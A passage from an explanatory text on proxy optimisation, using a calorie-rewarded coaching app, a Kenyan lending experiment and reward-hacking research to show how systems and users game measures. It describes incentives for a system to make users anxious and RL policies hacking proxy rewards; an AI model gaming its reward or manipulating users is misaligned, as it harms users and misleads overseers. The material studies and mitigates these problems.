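Eating more is probably the most common of these responses, because it's easy and the user isn't trying to deceive anyone. In the earlier example, a user who ate back all 375 calories the device reported for a walk ended up with a daily surplus of 159 calories. The reward doesn't include food, so the app would record the same success whether or not the user ate those calories back.

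Users have a reason to shake a fitness tracker only when someone pays them for the calories it records. Suppose an insurer pays a dollar for every 300 calories, and a user can earn it with a half-hour walk or 20 minutes of arm-waving in front of the television. Many people would still walk, because they like walking or dislike cheating. Designers can estimate the time and effort cheating takes by trying to fool the device themselves, but they can't learn from this how many users would cheat.

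A user can overtrain without cheating, because the heart-rate range limits how hard they exercise but not for how long. A third hour at 130 beats a minute adds as much reward as the first, and an injury caused by that hour may appear the following week, after the reward has been recorded.

When annoyed users leave, they distort the dashboard as well as the training data. Suppose 700 users burn an average of 400 calories a day through exercise and 300 others burn 200. The average is 340. If the second group leaves, the average rises by 18% to 400, although nobody is exercising more. The total falls from 340,000 to 280,000, so a dashboard that showed both the average and the total would reveal the loss.

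The app may also learn to prompt people who were about to move anyway. Suppose it can send a user one prompt a day. At half past five the user normally walks home and burns 200 calories in the next hour, and a prompt adds 5. At three o'clock the user sits at a desk and burns 20 calories above rest, and a prompt adds 40.

| Time of prompt | Calories in the next hour without it | Calories with it | Calories it adds |
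|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 pm | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 5:30 pm | 200 | 205 | 5 |

A report that ranks prompts by the calories burned afterwards favours those sent at half past five. An algorithm avoids this mistake if it compares sending a prompt with sending no prompt at the same moment, as HeartSteps does. The prompt writers can still make the mistake if their report shows only the third column.

### Does the app gain by changing its user?

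A list of participants describes what people may do to the app. A causal influence diagram helps a designer work out whether the app has an incentive to influence those people. The diagram shows the app's decision, the quantity the app maximises (its utility) and every other relevant factor, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example similar to the coaching app. A system recommends how many calories a user should eat to maximise fitness. It can't observe physical activity, so it relies on a step count. A causal influence diagram of the system shows that the step count is useful to it, but a walking distance calculated from the same steps is not, because it adds no information.

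In that example, fitness itself is the utility. A diagram of the coaching app has to use the device's calorie estimate instead, because training maximises the estimate. Designers who write "health" in that position will hide the failure they are looking for. The main paths are:

- prompt → exercise → movement and pulse → calorie estimate
- prompt → arm-waving → movement → calorie estimate
- prompt → worry about the total → exercise → movement and pulse → calorie estimate
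- prompt → annoyance → whether the user wears the device → calorie estimate
- prompt → exercise → health

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove a simple test for reading such a diagram. Whatever the numbers, the system can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its utility. Such a path makes an incentive possible, but the incentive's strength depends on details that the diagram leaves out.

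The user's worry passes the test, so the app may gain by making people anxious about their totals. Health doesn't pass, because no arrow leads from it to the day's calorie estimate, so the app has no incentive to harm or protect it. If the designers rewarded calories over a whole year, the diagram would gain a path from health to the reward, because an injury would reduce later exercise. The app would then have an incentive to prevent injuries, but also a stronger incentive to cultivate anxiety, since an anxious user might exercise all year.

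Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a feed whose posts can change users' opinions and so make their clicks more predictable. They propose rewarding the feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The feed then gains nothing by changing opinions, provided the model describes the original user accurately. This remedy suits a coaching app less well. Rewarding the app only for the calories that a new user would have burned would remove its incentive to make people anxious, but also its incentive to help them come to enjoy exercise.

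Designers can be more selective by deciding which changes in the user should not count toward an action's score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of a situation "delicate" if designers struggle to specify what they want from it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. The method scores each action as if the delicate part were what it would have been under a default action, such as sending no prompt.

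Suppose a friendly prompt adds 60 calories, while a prompt that shames the user adds 40 by suggesting a walk and another 50 by making the user anxious. An app that maximises the total will choose the shaming prompt, because it adds 90 calories. If the designer calculates the score with anxiety held at the level it would have had without a prompt, the shaming prompt adds only 40 and the app will choose the friendly one.

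Removing an incentive doesn't prevent accidents. A friendly prompt may still make some users anxious, and the revised score wouldn't reflect that either. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where unintended influence is unlikely to do much harm. Beyond a single step, experiments can't generally measure the effects the method needs, so designers have to rely on a model of how users change.

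Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams require knowledge of what causes what, are poorly suited to relationships that change over time, and don't show which incentives are stronger. A diagram also can't reveal a problem that depends on an arrow the designer left out. The participant list helps because each possible response in it suggests a path to add.

### Tracing one bad prompt to its causes

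Safety engineers have long analysed what could go wrong before a system enters service. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists aerospace, defence and nuclear power among the industries that use it. Analysts use STPA to find how interactions, as well as broken parts, could cause accidents, so it suits an app that could cause harm even when its software works exactly as its developers intended.

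STPA has four steps, here applied to the coaching app:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** One loss is an injured user. The hazard, a condition that can lead to the loss, is that the app encourages exercise the user isn't fit to do.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The app sends prompts to the user and receives readings from the device. Staff set the heart-rate range and receive the dashboard. Managers set targets for the staff.
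3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks what would happen if each action were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short.
4. **Explain how each one could happen.** The explanations may involve software, people or the organisation.

At eight in the evening, the app might suggest a brisk twenty-minute walk to a user who ran for an hour that morning and now has a sore knee. The device can't detect pain, and the user's pulse has stayed within the range all day, so no check stops the message. In past data, people who had already exercised often responded well to a second prompt, but some of those who got hurt took the device off, so the training data contain little about them. The reward doesn't count effects after midnight. Staff could notice the pattern, but their dashboard shows average calories and doesn't report injuries. The user could ignore the prompt,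 but an insurer is paying for the walk, which gives the user a reason to take it.

Only some of these causes are in the model. The designers could add a "sore today" button, limit daily exercise, collect injury reports and make a named person responsible for reading them. STPA requires them to analyse these new controls too. A user who wants the discount may not press the button, and the person reading the reports may stop paying attention after a hundred harmless ones.

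Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried the method on an app that recommends walking trails, using the language model GPT-4o for much of the listing. They identified 20 groups with an interest in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They say they wouldn't otherwise have anticipated the hazard that the app might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions.

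When Hong and colleagues reviewed their own safeguards, they found their monitoring plan naive because it provided a dashboard but no procedure to ensure that anyone checked it regularly or kept checking after too many alerts. The exercise shows that the method can produce useful ideas with little effort, but not how many of the 50 hazards would have occurred or which serious ones were missing from the list. People also had to decide which suggestions mattered, and they designed safeguards for only three of the hazards.

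Analysis without such help takes longer. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis of one part of the development of text-to-image systems. STPA produced a list of unsafe control actions with matching safety requirements. Twelve hours is little for a company with a million users, but it must repeat the analysis when the system changes.

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage ethical and social risks at six companies. STPA was new to many of them, so most of their comments on it are first impressions. They liked starting from the people affected and what those people could lose. They found it hard to decide where the system ends, particularly for a general-purpose model with no fixed use. One said it was difficult even to get colleagues to write down a model of an entire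 system.

The interviewees were also concerned about incentives. Product teams said that risk work didn't match how the company measured their performance, and one ethics analyst called it "not revenue generating work". Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this in a company that rewards people for launching products but not for finding reasons to delay them.

According to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, most earlier research on STPA for learning systems examined only how they operate after deployment. For the coaching app, an analysis limited to operation would miss the choice of training data and the decision to retrain, both of which contributed to the badly timed prompt. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that STPA also needs to be adapted for AI because AI's behaviour is partly probabilistic and its capabilities are spread across many components.

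### Keeping a record of the reward

An analysis loses value when nobody updates it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that reward, and how both change after launch.

| Section | What the coaching app's report might contain |
|---|---|
| System details | The company responsible, the dates the reward is in use, and a contact address |
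| Optimisation intent | Better health as the goal, estimated calories as the reward, injuries and departures as figures to watch, and known tricks such as arm-waving |
| Institutional interface | Insurers and employers who pay for activity, and how a user can dispute a total |
| Implementation | The device's formula, the heart-rate range, the retraining schedule, and the treatment of data from people who leave |
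| Evaluation | Accuracy by age and body fat, and what tests before launch couldn't establish |
| System maintenance | A review every three months, events that require an earlier review, and a change log |

Unlike documents that describe a model at one moment, a Reward Report has a change log. Suppose staff raise the upper heart-rate limit to 150 in March because average calories have stopped growing. By May the average is up 6%, but twice as many people are leaving. A description of the current model would include only the limit of 150. The log would also record why staff changed it, what they expected and what followed, so a reader could ask whether the departures explain the higher average.

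Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender, a traffic-control project and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. For the chatbot, they corresponded with its designers and used documents Meta had published. Writing that report raised questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead it to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. These examples show that outsiders can write such reports with a company's help. Gilbert and colleagues don't test whether a report has changed a design or prevented harm.

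Gilbert and colleagues accept that no document will list every failure. They consider it unrealistic to describe every possible specification in advance, and regard some effects on the wider world as unavoidable. A company may also fill in the report once and forget it, so they propose revising it on a schedule and whenever a named event occurs, such as a safety figure crossing a threshold or a group of affected people using an agreed right to demand an audit.

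That answer works only if somebody enforces it. A company can meet a quarterly deadline by changing the date on a report, which would make the number of completed reports another bad proxy. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, the earlier paper that introduced the idea, Gilbert and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to audit design choices and challenge them in court, and they expected trade regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to read the reports. An outside reader could compare the log with complaints, injury records and the company's own announcements, and that check would be much harder to pass by just changing a date.

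### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this analysis for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, which seems to include shaking a wrist device to earn a discount. If a system continues to learn after launch, its developers must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

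An ordinary coaching app would probably not count as high-risk. It could if an insurer used it to assess customers or set prices for health or life insurance, or if an employer used it to evaluate staff. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as these insurance and employment ones, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as some medical devices.

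## Can trials and simulations show the response before launch?

Under the AI Act, providers are expected to foresee misuse that follows from predictable behaviour, but a designer can't learn from a list of possible responses how common each one will be. One way to find out is to offer people real money and watch what they do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this in Kenya (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025). They used the results to build a strategy-robust rule, then tested it on people who were trying to beat it.

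### Paying people to change their phone habits

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that set loan amounts based on how applicants use their phones, so borrowers have a reason to work out which behavior qualifies them for larger loans. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

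Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans themselves, so they built an app that paid people according to what it predicted about them. In Nairobi, 1,557 adults installed it. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location.

The researchers spent the first 19 weeks measuring how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks participants earned a flat payment whatever they did, which showed their usual habits. In other weeks the app offered a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Because the amounts were random, the researchers could attribute systematic changes in behaviour to the money.

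As with the insurer's discount for activity, the number of extra calls should equal the reward divided by the cost. The researchers observed the reward and the extra calls, so they could calculate the cost.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra per week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

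The pattern is plausible, since texts are cheap to send and incoming messages depend on someone else sending them. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

### A rule that expects uneven gaming

An ordinary linear rule predicts a characteristic y, such as income, from usual behaviour x. It chooses an intercept α and a weight β that make the average of (y − α − βx)² as small as possible. The strategy-robust version replaces usual behaviour with the behaviour people are expected to show under the rule:

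(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

The weight now appears twice, because it determines both how much a behaviour counts and how much people change it. The designer doesn't know each applicant's cost c, so the calculation averages over the range of costs found in the experiment.

Suppose a lender could predict y well from the number of calls if nobody gamed the rule, and the best weight would then be 1. Usual calls and the ease of making extra calls (1/c) each have a standard deviation of 1 across people, and this ease is unrelated to y or to usual calls. Apart from the randomness in y, the squared error has two parts.

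| Weight on calls | Error from using too little of the signal | Error from uneven gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a weight of 1, the rule is no better than one that ignores calls. Halving the weight halves both the number of extra calls people make and the effect of each call on the score, so gaming distorts scores a quarter as much and the squared error from gaming falls to a sixteenth. The best weight is 0.59, which keeps most of the signal. If everyone found calls equally easy to fake, the lender could keep the weight at 1 and just lower the intercept.

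The standard version of the Kenyan rule for income added 0.63 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust version kept most of the weight on calls (0.54) but cut the weight on texts to 0.11, and it replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were slightly harder to fake. Dropping every behaviour that is easy to fake would have been cruder, and in the researchers' simulations it sometimes discarded too much useful information.

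A robust rule may even put more weight on a behaviour that people can fake. If the people who find it easy to fake also tend to be the ones a lender is looking for, their faking helps the lender identify them.

### The test under real incentives

In the last eight weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income or scored well on an intelligence test. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard or a robust rule. They told some participants only what the app was meant to guess, and showed others the full formula and a calculator for trying different numbers of calls and texts.

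The table gives the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what it would have paid them with accurate information.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while disclosing the robust rule raised its error by about 11%. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than the hidden standard rule's and 11% lower than the disclosed standard rule's. The difference between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant across all the characteristics together, but for income alone it could easily have been chance.

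Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report the same four errors in the online appendix to the published version. Earlier drafts gave somewhat different losses. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), which also reports 1,557 participants, put them at 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) at 17% and 6%. The robust rule did better in every draft, but the size of its advantage depends on the details of the analysis. The standard error on the 9.3% figure is 4.2 percentage points.

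People who could not see the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Across all the rules, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against the rule's incentives. When people could see the formula, 75% of the changes followed the incentives. Secrecy therefore protected the standard rule during this short test, but a fraudster with 30 SIM cards has more time to learn what the rule rewards.

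Several features of the experiment limit how far the results apply:

- **Simple rules.** Each was linear and used at most three behaviours, so that people could read it on a small screen. A lender's model may use hundreds.
- **Small, brief rewards.** Average payouts under the disclosed rules were under $4, and each challenge lasted a week. This was close to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but people might work much harder for a job or a mortgage.
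- **Weak predictions.** Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so there was little accuracy to lose.
- **Favourable cases.** The researchers preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably. They acknowledge that these may be more sensitive to gaming than a random selection would be.
- **Dropouts.** About 970 people were still active in January 2020, and the analysis covers only weeks in which a participant opted in and uploaded data.

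The experiment also measured only gaming, because making more calls doesn't make anyone richer. A coaching app's developers would need to find out how much of a rise in activity was real.

### What a small user test misses

Most companies use a simpler trial, called an A/B test. They give a random 1% of users the new version, leave the rest with the old one, and compare the two groups after a few weeks. This shows how those users respond during those weeks. If the measure is poor, the wrong version can score higher. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, did well in a user trial, but the company soon withdrew it. Even with a good measure, some responses don't occur during a small, short test.

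A short trial can underestimate effects that build up slowly. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to the music service Pandora to hear different numbers of adverts, and kept them in the same groups for 21 months. Extra adverts reduced listening about three times as much as a one-month test would have suggested. A short trial of a coaching app could similarly miss injuries from overtraining, or users gradually learning to ignore its prompts.

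Other effects arise because users affect each other. In the earlier example of 2,000 drivers leaving a concert, the main road always takes 25 minutes, and a shortcut takes 10 minutes plus a minute for every 100 cars that use it. If a navigation app recommends the shortcut to a test group of 20 drivers, they get through in about 10 minutes and seem to save 15. If the app then recommends it to everyone, the shortcut takes 30 minutes, 5 more than the main road.

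The Kenyan estimates may have a similar weakness. Incoming calls were hard to fake partly because they required someone else's help. If a lender rewarded incoming calls nationwide, two borrowers could call each other repeatedly and both would gain.

Producers and applicants may not respond until a rule covers everyone. Suppose an angry post gets 50% more views under a new ranking. If the platform tests that ranking on 1% of viewers, the author's total audience grows by only 0.5%, too little to notice or to justify writing differently. After a full launch, the audience grows by 50%. The Polish party that made its posts more negative was responding to a ranking Facebook had already launched for everyone.

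### Randomising groups and keeping holdouts

Researchers can capture effects between users by assigning whole groups, such as towns, schools or workplaces, to the new version. Within each group, people then interact with others who have the same version, roughly as they would after launch.

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied a French programme that helped educated young people find work. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly offered it to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible job seekers. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But the gains didn't last, and some came at the expense of other job seekers in the same area. In an ordinary trial, those losses would have made the programme look more effective by making the comparison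 group's results worse.

A trial is less precise when it assigns groups instead of individuals, because people in the same group tend to resemble each other. Suppose a company tests its coaching app on 10,000 employees by assigning 100 workplaces of equal size, and 5% of the variation in activity is between workplaces. The trial is then about as precise as one that assigned 1,700 people individually. The groups must also be reasonably separate. A town is a good unit for traffic, but a platform whose authors write for the whole world may need to change its ranking for an entire language before those authors respond.

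To measure slow effects, a company can keep a small random group on the old version for a year or more after launch, which is called a long-term holdout. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a related method that Google has used to measure how people learn to ignore adverts. Google showed two groups different adverts for a period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks came from what people had learned earlier. The findings contributed to a decision to halve the number of adverts on Google's mobile search pages.

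People in a holdout group, who keep the old ranking, still see what others produce. If a new ranking leads authors to write angrier posts, the holdout group will see some of those posts too, and the comparison will understate the harm. A company can partly correct for this by comparing regions that launch at different times. It should also count people who leave, since their departure can raise the average among those who remain.

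### When an early measure can replace a late one

Holdouts take time, and a designer may have to decide this month whether prompts will improve health in five years. Medical researchers call an early measure that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. Ross Prentice, a statistician, set out the standard test in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). The surrogate must help to predict the outcome, and once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a person received must tell us nothing more:

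P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

If weekly activity were a perfect surrogate for later health, people prompted by the app would have the same later health, as a group, as equally active people who weren't prompted. This requirement is much stronger than a correlation between activity and health. Testing it properly requires a trial that has already measured later health, and a small trial may not detect a difference that matters.

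Suppose a trial of the coaching app gives prompts to 1,000 users and none to another 1,000. In each group, 600 people have healthy joints and 400 have bad knees. Becoming active improves later health by 2 points for people with healthy joints and worsens it by 2 points for those with bad knees. Health stays the same for people who don't become active.

| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
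| Active users with healthy joints | 300 | 330 |
| Active users with bad knees | 40 | 240 |
| Share of users who are active | 34% | 57% |
| Average change in health | +0.52 | +0.18 |

Prompts increase activity. Among people without prompts, the active ones gain 1.53 points on average and the inactive ones gain nothing. If everyone became active, the average gain would be 0.4 points. Yet the prompts make health worse, because they mostly persuade the people whom activity harms. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Prentice's condition fails here because active users gain only 0.32 points on average with prompts, compared with 1.53 without them.

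The reversal can also happen when a treatment does harm in some other way. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used drugs to suppress the extra beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial of two such drugs. The trial enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

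*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to combine several early measures, which can help. Researchers use older records to predict the long-term outcome from a set of short-term ones. They then apply the resulting formula to everyone in the new trial and compare the average predictions for the two groups. In a test on a California job-training experiment, a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

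For the method to work, Prentice's condition must hold for the whole set of measures, and early and late outcomes must be related in the same way in the old records and the new trial. In the knee example, an index based only on activity would predict a gain of 0.35 points from prompts, when the true effect is a loss of 0.34. An index that also included the condition of users' knees would predict the loss correctly.

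An index, like any other proxy, may stop tracking the long-term outcome once developers train a system to raise it, so they need to keep checking the index against that outcome.

### Hand-built simulations

A simulation can cover ten years in an afternoon, and it harms no one even if the system is badly designed. In a hand-built simulation, the designer writes formulas for how users behave and tests the system on these simulated users. *Personalized HeartSteps* built such a simulation from the first HeartSteps trial's data and used it to choose settings for its learning algorithm.

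Björkegren and colleagues also simulated people gaming a rule based on three behaviours, in a case chosen to show how much damage gaming can do. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once the simulated people responded. Retraining didn't help, because the rule switched back and forth between relying on the behaviour that was easiest to game and ignoring it. The robust rule's error was about 7 both before and after people responded.

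The results in Kenya were less dramatic. Even a simulation using costs measured in the experiment overestimated the error of the standard rules. It predicted an error of $7.78 with the formula disclosed, and the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.02, and the actual error was $4.13. The simulation was better at ranking the rules than at predicting how badly the worst ones would do, but a ranking may be enough for a designer who only wants to avoid the worst ones.

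The costs are much harder to estimate without an experiment. A survey asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. For the behaviours used in the income and intelligence rules, the survey costs ranged from about 3.8 to 5.9, while the measured costs ranged from 0.035 to 3.5. Respondents missed how much easier it was to send texts than to make calls. Still, in simulations, using these rough guesses gave most of the benefit of using measured costs for the income rule, but none of it for the intelligence rule.

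A hand-built simulation also includes only the tricks its designer thought of. One respondent in the survey pointed out that if people were paid more per second of calling than the call cost, two friends could start a call, set their phones aside and leave the line open all day. A designer wouldn't learn of this trick from a formula for the cost of a call.

### Language models that play people

A language model can suggest such tricks, and researchers increasingly use these models to stand in for participants. They describe a person and a situation, ask the model what that person would do, and repeat this for hundreds of invented people. The simulations are best at predicting whether an average will rise or fall. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews two comparisons across large sets of experiments, in which simulated effects correlated with human effects at roughly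 0.85 and 0.5. In both, the models overestimated the size of the effects.

In *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three language models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects. But when the original study had found no effect, the models produced a statistically significant one 68% to 83% of the time. A company that relied on them to choose between designs would see many differences that real users wouldn't show. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave models the same information as each person in a survey experiment on judging the accuracy of claims. The models matched the direction of several effects but did not consistently match their size.

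Models do worse at reproducing how people differ. *SimBench* (2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether a model can predict the distribution of a group's answers. The best model scored about 41 out of 100. Training a model to follow instructions helped in one respect but also made its answers less varied, which hurt most on questions where people disagree. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues used detailed information about particular people to build simulated versions of them. Across 19 studies, the correlation between the simulated and real answers averaged only about 0.2.

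Simulated people can also be unrealistically accurate. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared models with people in experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or how far to revise a forecast after new sales figures. Like people, the models overreacted when demand was stable and underreacted when it was changing, but on average their decisions were closer to the best possible ones than people's were. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) lists excessive accuracy and sensitivity to small changes in the instructions among the known biases of simulated participants.

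These weaknesses can seriously distort predictions of gaming in opposite directions, and the errors won't reliably cancel out. Gaming does lasting damage when some people find it easier than others, so simulated applicants who are too alike will make a fragile rule look safe. Applicants who are too rational will make a safe rule look fragile, because they will exploit a formula that most Kenyans couldn't guess.

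Many of these tests used older models, such as GPT-4, and newer models may simulate people more realistically. A more basic gap is that the tests mostly compare models' answers with people's in surveys, written scenarios and laboratory games. None follows people as they learn how a new model scores them and change their behaviour to get a loan, a discount or a larger audience. The business experiments come closest because players choose actions that affect a payoff, but that payoff doesn't depend on a model's prediction about the player.

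Researchers could test simulations directly against the Kenyan data. They could offer simulated Nairobi residents the same random payments, calculate how much changing each behaviour seems to cost them, and compare the estimates with the measured costs. They would have to use a model trained before the experiment's results became public, or run a new experiment, because a more recent model may have learned from them that texts are easy to fake.

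## Which design changes reduce the damage?

Designers who foresee a failure can limit how strongly the system optimizes its proxy, change the proxy, control what people know about the rule, or prepare to stop the system.

| Change | What it assumes | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system close to a trusted one | The proxy tracks the goal under the trusted system | Some real improvements | People change what the records mean |
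| Add metrics or limits | Designers can measure most of what matters | More data and harder trade-offs | The system damages whatever is still missing |
| Ask people for later judgements | People can judge the effects and will answer | Slow, patchy data | The system learns to improve the answers |
| Remove the gain from influencing users | Designers know how the system affects users | Some useful influence | The system does harm by accident |
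| Hide the rule | People can't work it out | Honest applicants can't prepare | Insiders learn it and others guess wrong |
| Stop when an independent measure worsens | The harm shows up in time | Extra measurement and false alarms | The harm appears late or goes unreported |

### Staying close to a trusted system

One way to limit optimisation is to stop training early. Another, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose in *Correlated Proxies*, is to penalise a system for straying from a policy that people already trust. They argue that designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the trusted policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

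In the traffic simulation described earlier, high average speed correlates with short journeys as long as cars behave like human drivers. Human drivers hardly ever park on a slip road, so this correlation can't be relied on to evaluate a policy that does.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the trusted policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the old policy's. To calculate it, we square each new frequency, divide by the old frequency, add up the results and subtract 1.

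Suppose hard evening workouts make up 10% of what happens under a trusted coaching app, and a new version raises them to 20% while keeping everything else in proportion. Then χ² is 0.11. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy must rise by more than 0.2 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real gain. If those workouts had risen to 20% from only 1%, χ² would be 3.65 and the proxy would have to rise by more than 1.15 standard deviations. If they had never happened under the trusted app, the formula would guarantee nothing.

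Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind, but it usually compares the choices that two policies make in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often each situation arises. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes almost the same individual choices, but the patient's blood glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range.

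The table gives the median true reward from five training runs. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2.

| Setting | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty on choices | χ² penalty on situations and choices | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
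| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all five settings. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced, but in the epidemic simulation it achieved only 11%. These figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty. A designer who could measure the true reward that easily might not need a proxy. In the language-model setting, the "true" reward was just a larger reward model.

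A penalty can block good changes along with bad ones. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for a penalty strength that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a trusted policy and a hacking one. They used ten training runs in each of four small grid worlds. With one way of turning learned values into actions, such a strength existed in every run in one world and in no runs in the other three. With another, it existed in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the world and the penalty. They compared finished policies and didn't train new ones with the penalty, which might still have produced a good compromise.

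The paper's own method needs no trusted policy. When a reward differs from the learner's prediction, the learner predicts how it would behave after learning from that experience. It discards the experience if its current reward estimate rates that behaviour as worse. This performed about as well as training on the true reward in the four grid worlds and three robot simulations. But the method needs initial data that contain no hacking, and it can't help if those data already reward the wrong behaviour. Simply freezing the initial reward estimate worked as well in five of the seven tasks.

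The distribution of the proxy's errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common, a policy can earn an extremely high proxy reward under the usual KL penalty for language models with almost no gain in true value. The penalty does lead to real gains when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value.

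### When people change what the records mean

Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the environment keeps responding to actions in the same way and that the correlation measured under the trusted policy still holds, but people can break both assumptions.

Suppose 95% of the walks that a trusted coaching app records are real. An insurer then starts paying for walks, and only 60% of the recorded walks are real because some users shake the device. If the app sends the same prompts and records the same number of walks, the measured χ² and the penalty are both zero, even though real walking has fallen by more than a third. A complete description of the situation would include the shaking, but the app can't detect it. The designers would have to measure the correlation again after people had responded to the payments.

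Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make Laidlaw and colleagues' method more cautious by training a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their method did better than the original on worst-case reward, though it was designed to improve that. The designer still has to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is currently no principled way to do so. A low value could account for some gaming, but only a study of users could show how low it should be.

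### Adding more measures

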